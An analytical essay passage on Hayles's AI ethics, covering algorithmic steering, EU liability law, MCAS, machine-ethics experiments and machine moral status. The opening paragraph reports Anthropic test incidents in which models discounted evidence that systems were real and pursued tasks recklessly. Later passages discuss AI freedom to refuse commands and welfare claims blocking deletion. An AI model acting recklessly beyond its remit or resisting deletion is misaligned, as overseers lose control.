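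Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but correcting that human error would not have changed the models' tendencies. Anthropic was responsible for dealing with both faults, even though a partner had built the tests.

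### Steering people and reusing their data

On The Good Robot, Hayles describes two harms that people may never notice, unlike a plane crash. One is steering, in which an algorithm can predict what someone is about to do and intervene before they are conscious of it, with what she calls "subliminal pointers". She thinks companies use this mainly to sell things.

The argument from speed needs qualifying. A shopping site may pick ten products in a few milliseconds, but the customer can then spend a minute choosing among them or close the page. The customer still cannot see how the software picked those ten or what it left out. Hayles gives no figures for how much such prompts change behaviour, and the effect presumably varies a great deal. Her concern is most convincing where the company knows what tends to work on a particular person and that person does not know the company is trying to influence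 them.

The other harm is the reuse of data. For example, Hayles says that people who have their picture taken for a driving licence agree to that use, but not to the police later scanning the photo with face recognition to find a suspect.

For remedies, Hayles draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, author of *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, and Antoinette Rouvroy, who writes on "algorithmic governmentality" (roughly, governing people through predictions drawn from data). According to Hayles, both stress the need for laws on surveillance and on systems that act on a person's predicted behaviour. She adds data privacy and a right to opt out of surveillance.

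A limit on what organisations may do with data is more promising than a right to opt out, which protects only people who know about the surveillance and use the right. A law forbidding the police to search licence photos would protect every driver, including those who have never heard of face recognition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already contains a principle of this kind, purpose limitation, though with exceptions.

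Hayles also wants ethics "baked in" from the start of a design. She advises humanities scholars to visit engineers in their laboratories while the design is still open, and to expect that some of their suggestions will be useless. She has reservations about Sarah Spiekermann's book *Ethical IT Innovation*, but endorses its central advice to begin with the values a product should serve rather than the impressive things it could do.

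Boeing's experience suggests that this is necessary but not enough. Its own requirements stated that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". This was a sensible value, but the finished system violated it. Avoiding simulator training was also a design objective, and Boeing had a financial incentive to meet it. When an engineer proposed an extra computer-based airspeed check in 2013, management rejected it because of the cost and the possible effect on training. In 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to be more powerful without doing a new failure analysis. Designers therefore need to revisit their original values whenever they change the product, and somebody needs the authority to stop the work when a change conflicts with those values.

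### Person, firm or system in European law

The following comparison is about whether recent European laws hold a person, a firm or a whole system responsible for harm. The comparison is not Hayles's, since she does not discuss this legislation in these interviews.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

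The directive places liability on the firm, so the claimant does not need to find the engineer who made the mistake. If several firms are liable, the claimant can claim the full amount from any one of them. Forkner's intentions would be irrelevant under such a rule. However, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge at the time, so part of the responsibility gap may remain for systems that learn. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a breach of privacy as such, so it would be of little use to a driver whose licence photo ends up in a police search.

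The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sued on the basis of fault. If a defendant had breached a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did. Claims would have been made against the person or firm at fault, and could have covered harms such as discrimination where national law recognised them. The Commission has since withdrawn the directive. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider regulatory retreat. Victims of such harms now depend more on national rules, which differ between member states.

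Customers can win claims against firms over AI errors without a special law on AI. Medsker and Virmani recount a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812. He knew who had misled him and what it had cost him, which is rarely so clear when several systems contribute to a harm.

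Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to Hayles's way of thinking, because it addresses a person and a machine working together. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It is not yet having much effect. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU's Digital Omnibus proposal has pushed meaningful enforcement of the Act to 2027 or 2028.

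Even so, the article covers only part of an assemblage. A company can appoint a reviewer, give them hundreds of decisions an hour to approve, and blame them when one goes wrong. Medsker and Virmani call this use of human oversight a liability shield. They argue that reviewers need enough time to judge, and need to know why the system proposes an action and whether it is reversible. They also argue that the system itself must enforce a reviewer's refusal.

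Aviation has its own safety rules, so Article 14 would not have governed MCAS, but the Lion Air crash shows why a means of stopping the machine is not enough. The pilots had switches that would have disabled MCAS, but Boeing had not told them that the system existed, and the previous crew had not recorded in the log that the switches had worked the day before.

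## Whether machines can learn ethical norms or deserve ethical consideration

MCAS pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down without calculating how that would affect the people on board. Researchers in machine ethics want systems that make such calculations. In her chapter, Hayles also asks whether designers can make algorithms that evolve ethical norms.

Designers can write ethical rules themselves, or let many agents interact and see which norms emerge. People can inspect a written rule before relying on it, but its author has to foresee the situations it will apply to. Interaction may produce norms for situations nobody foresaw, though those norms won't necessarily be good. Two experiments Hayles cites rely on standards that people wrote.

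### A robot that predicts harm

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. Every half-second the software tried out about 30 possible moves, looked ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby. They explain the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. Zero means safe and ten means fatal:

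| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still. This one also has a rule that if its moves affect the person's safety, it must choose the one least dangerous to her, even at the expense of its own safety. So it turns right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

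In the trials, a second robot that could not detect the hole stood in for the person, and the ethical robot intercepted it every time. The researchers then sent a third robot towards the hole too. Winfield (2014) reports the results in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of the others 16 times and both 3 times. In the other 14, it saved neither, although it had time to reach one. It would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for both.

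Even the successes depended partly on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the software sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other. The researchers deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought the choice was one for ethics rather than engineering. That seems overcautious for two identical robots, since tossing a coin is clearly better than saving neither, though a coin toss would be harder to justify if one of the two were a child. A reader of the blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's robots toss a coin in such cases in *The Robots of Dawn*.

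The robot did not learn its norm. In a comment under the post, Winfield calls the robot "pathological" in a sense, because it can only behave as its program dictates. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he explains that he chose an ethics of consequences because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. The approach suits holes and collisions, but a broken promise would be much harder to rate on a scale from zero to ten.

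### Choosing norms by their values

In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) address how to choose the norms themselves. They imagine an authority with a long list of candidate norms, a limited budget and a ranking of moral values. Each norm receives a score for each value, from −1 if it works entirely against the value to 1 if it fully supports it. Software then searches for a set of compatible norms that serves the preferred values at a reasonable cost. With 5,000 norms and randomly assigned values, the median search took 227 seconds, compared with 199 seconds without values.

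Their example is an airport border. One candidate norm lets all passengers cross freely, and another makes everyone register a passport. Three more require a form from everyone, from locals only or from visitors only. This society has two values, free movement and safety, and prefers free movement. The method gives safety a random positive weight, ε₂, and free movement a weight of ε₁ + ε₂, which is always larger. Free crossing fully supports free movement and fully undermines safety, so it scores (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁. Each of the other norms does the reverse and scores −ε₁.

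The published solution lets everyone cross freely and makes either the locals or the visitors fill in a form. Under the formula above, this pair of norms scores zero, so free crossing alone would score higher. The pair wins only if the scoring ignores the harm each norm does to the other value. This looks like an error in the example rather than a flaw in the method, but it shows how much the choice of norms depends on the scoring.

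The solution also treats a form for locals and a form for visitors as equally good. Many people would object to a border that demanded paperwork only from foreigners, but the calculation can't account for that objection because fairness is not one of the two values. When the authority can't say which of two values matters more, random numbers determine their order.

Serramia and colleagues offer their method as an aid to lawmakers, for instance on a French website where citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law. They do not present it as a machine that makes moral judgements. A later paper by members of the same group, *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), describes simulated agents that learn from experience to behave in line with the value of civility. The researchers still choose that value and build it into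 the agents' training.

### Conventions among language models

Agents can also develop a norm that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see a record of its last five turns, but its instructions did not mention a group, and it was not rewarded for agreement across the group.

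One letter still took over, and with three of the four models tested this happened within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In the early turns of a version with only two letters, an agent whose first choice had matched repeated it 99.4 per cent of the time, while one whose first choice had failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A letter with a small lead therefore produces more matches, which increase its lead.

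Some letters won more often than others, even with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents had shown no significant preference on their first turn. The bias arose from their exchanges, so testing each agent alone would have missed it. This supports Hayles's advice to examine what an assemblage does as a whole. It also suggests that agents that behave well individually won't necessarily do so as a group.

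In a further test, the researchers added agents that always used a rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The size of the minority needed depended on which letter the group had been using.

Ashery and colleagues define conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares, and their examples range from handshakes to moral judgements. Moral judgements fit this definition badly. In the naming game, it makes no difference whether a group settles on Q or M. An agent's only reason to use Q is that the others do, and it loses points when its choice doesn't match theirs. But a rule against torturing prisoners would still apply in a prison where every guard broke it, and a guard who refused to join in would be right.

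Some conventions do have moral weight. Britain's rule of driving on the left is arbitrary, but a driver who breaks it may kill somebody. The rule has moral weight because breaking it endangers other people, and the naming game involves no other people. Convergence can even be harmful. If the pricing programs of rival shops learned never to undercut one another, their convention would be stable, but customers would pay more.

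So machines can develop shared norms without anyone dictating the content. Such a norm is ethical only if the process that produces it also takes account of the interests of those it affects. In all these experiments, people decided what counted as success for the software. On Hayles's view, the people who set such parameters are responsible for them.

### Cognizers, conscious beings and moral patients

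The other question about machines in Hayles's chapter is whether any of them might be a moral patient, with interests that count morally.

Being a cognizer does not settle whether a machine deserves ethical consideration. A tree that turns its leaves to the sun is a cognizer in Hayles's sense, but few people think a gardener wrongs it by pruning it. Most people look for consciousness, because a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. Some environmental philosophers disagree and extend moral consideration to all living things. A being can also deserve moral consideration without being able to act morally. A newborn baby cannot follow an ethical rule, but its interests still count. Following an ethical rule does not seem to be enough to deserve consideration either, since Winfield's robot followed one and he presumably wronged nobody by switching it off.

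In her first interview on The Good Robot, Hayles said that she knew of no AI system that anyone had shown to be conscious. A system may model consciousness, she said, but that is different from having it. People assume that others are conscious because they are fellow humans. This reasoning does not apply to a machine that imitates a human very well, but Hayles expected people to project consciousness onto it anyway.

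Hayles also put human values first and said that the fate of the human species matters very much. She was replying to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thinks people should recognise advanced AI as their children, in which case that fate would matter less.

Her book *Bacteria to AI* (2025) has a different emphasis. Larsen (2026), in a review also titled *Bacteria to AI*, quotes a passage in which Hayles wants humans to see themselves as guardians, responsible for the welfare of "all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". Hayles also suggests that creative AI would need the freedom to refuse a command if it judged the problem uninteresting, although she wants regulation to protect human safety and rights. Another review, BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, presents this freedom as a way to benefit from AI's creative potential, a reason that would apply even if the system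 had no interests of its own.

Hayles is somewhat more open to machine consciousness in interviews from the same period. In Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), she says it is a mistake to treat consciousness as something one either has or lacks. She adds that if GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, was closer to consciousness than earlier systems, conscious synthetic intelligence might not be so far off. But in Electronic Book Review's *Interview with N. Katherine Hayles and Deena Larsen* (2026), she still describes a language model as having no emotions.

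Her view has therefore changed, though less than the word "guardians" suggests. She now thinks conscious machines may be nearer, though she doesn't say that any exist, and she includes technical systems among the beings whose welfare humans should look after. In 2021 she had already said that humans have a special responsibility for other species and the planet. She also remains wary of intelligent machines. In a post about page 99 of the book, Hayles discusses the environmentalist James Lovelock's prediction that such machines would enlist humans to help keep the Earth cool. She thinks they would be far more likely to try to exterminate humans as soon as possible.

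On Hayles's definition, guardianship of all cognitive beings covers even the bacteria that cause cholera and the software that picks advertisements. A guardian has to rank these beings and can't do so by cognition alone, because a chess program may be more sophisticated than a mouse in some respects and still feel nothing.

It is also unclear what welfare means for a program. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 649*, Hayles says that AI now seems to be evolving towards living things' purpose, which is to survive. But a computer virus also copies itself and evades deletion, and nobody owes it anything for that. A weaker reading of guardianship avoids this problem. People could look after technical systems because others depend on them, just as a museum curator has duties concerning a painting without owing the painting anything.

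### The robot in *Autonomous*

Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous* (2017), which Hayles discusses in *Bacteria to AI*, is about what could go wrong if a machine were a moral patient. Paladin, a military robot, is indentured and must work for an owner to pay off the cost of being built. People can be indentured too. Paladin hunts a drug pirate with a human agent, Eliasz, who becomes attached to the robot. He takes the human brain inside Paladin as evidence that his partner is really a woman, though Paladin uses it mainly to recognise faces. Later, Paladin gains access to more of the software and finds programs that had been producing loyalty and affection for Eliasz.

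Eliasz projects a human identity onto a very different kind of being, which Hayles warns against. Yet he would also be wrong to treat Paladin as equipment. The novel lets readers follow Paladin's thoughts, so they know Paladin is someone who can be wronged. Outside fiction, people would have to judge by a robot's behaviour alone, which its manufacturer can design. A robot's statement that it was happy in its work would be poor evidence if its owner had programmed it to be happy.

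Hayles said on The Good Robot that she knew of no successful novel about an artificial being with high cognitive abilities and no consciousness. She suspects that novels may need conscious characters. If so, fiction is useful for thinking about how people should treat a conscious machine, but it gives readers little practice in recognising one that lacks consciousness.

### Cayley's doubts about machine cognition

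John Cayley, who makes literary works with computers, thinks Hayles goes wrong much earlier in her argument. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*, Cayley (2026) tests her claim that feedback holds authors, readers and programs together in cognitive assemblages. He uses a short program of his own, which loads its own code as data and prints 256 pseudo-randomly selected words. The output gives him ideas about the philosopher Henri Bergson, whose work he has been studying. But only Cayley does any reading here, and neither the code nor its output responds to his thoughts.

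He draws on Aden Evens, a theorist of digital media, to argue that this is true of digital text in general. Inside the machine, a word on the screen is a pattern of ones and zeros that formal rules rearrange. Large language models are even further from language, in his view, because they work with tokens, fragments that are often shorter than words. A prompt connects with a database during processing, but it connects with meaning only when a person reads the result. He therefore prefers to call people and programs "codependent".

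On unSILOed Podcast, Hayles treats deterministic mechanisms as noncognitive, which lets her exclude the simplest programs. She gives five marks of cognition: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She says modern AI systems qualify. This answers Cayley's example of a small program, but it is hard to reconcile with Hayles's earlier argument from the "if/else" command. MCAS would probably no longer count as a cognizer either, because it did not learn.

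She replies more directly on meaning in The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), where she argues that words get much of their meaning from other words. A model can learn that "king" is related to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", and people don't learn what "democracy" means through touch. She accepts that a model's lack of a body limits what it can mean. By February 2026, according to Disintegrator's *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026), she was also saying that language models do not speak natural language, which brings her closer to Cayley's point about tokens.

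Cayley's case is strongest for the literary works he examines. It is weaker for the Los Angeles traffic system, where there is plainly feedback between drivers and software. He also gives too much weight to the fact that everything inside the computer follows formal rules, since brain cells follow the laws of chemistry. He allows that digital operations may be cognitive in an "impoverished" way, so the disagreement is partly about degree.

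His remark that digital systems have no body in a world that can nurture or threaten them matters more to whether machines deserve ethical consideration. If nothing is at stake for a machine, it has no welfare to protect, however well it handles words. Even if Hayles were right about cognition, she would still have to answer this objection.

### The Pope on rights and responsibility

Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

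Pope Leo had raised a similar concern in an encyclical that May. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarises his view that AI can make war easier by speeding up lethal decisions and distancing people from responsibility for them. Hayles also holds people responsible, blaming those behind a military drone rather than the drone.

She can also reply that something can deserve moral consideration without being responsible for its actions. Laws against cruelty protect dogs without holding them responsible for their bites or excusing their owners. Granting chatbots legal personhood is riskier, because it would have helped Air Canada when the airline tried to disown its chatbot's mistake. Guardianship does not require legal personhood.

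The Pope's warning still applies to guardianship in one respect. If people must protect the welfare of technical systems, a company could invoke that duty against a regulator's order to delete a dangerous model. Hayles, like Floridi and Sanders, wants people to be able to get rid of harmful software. To preserve that ability, she must give human values the priority she insisted on in her first interview, at least until there is good evidence that a machine can suffer.
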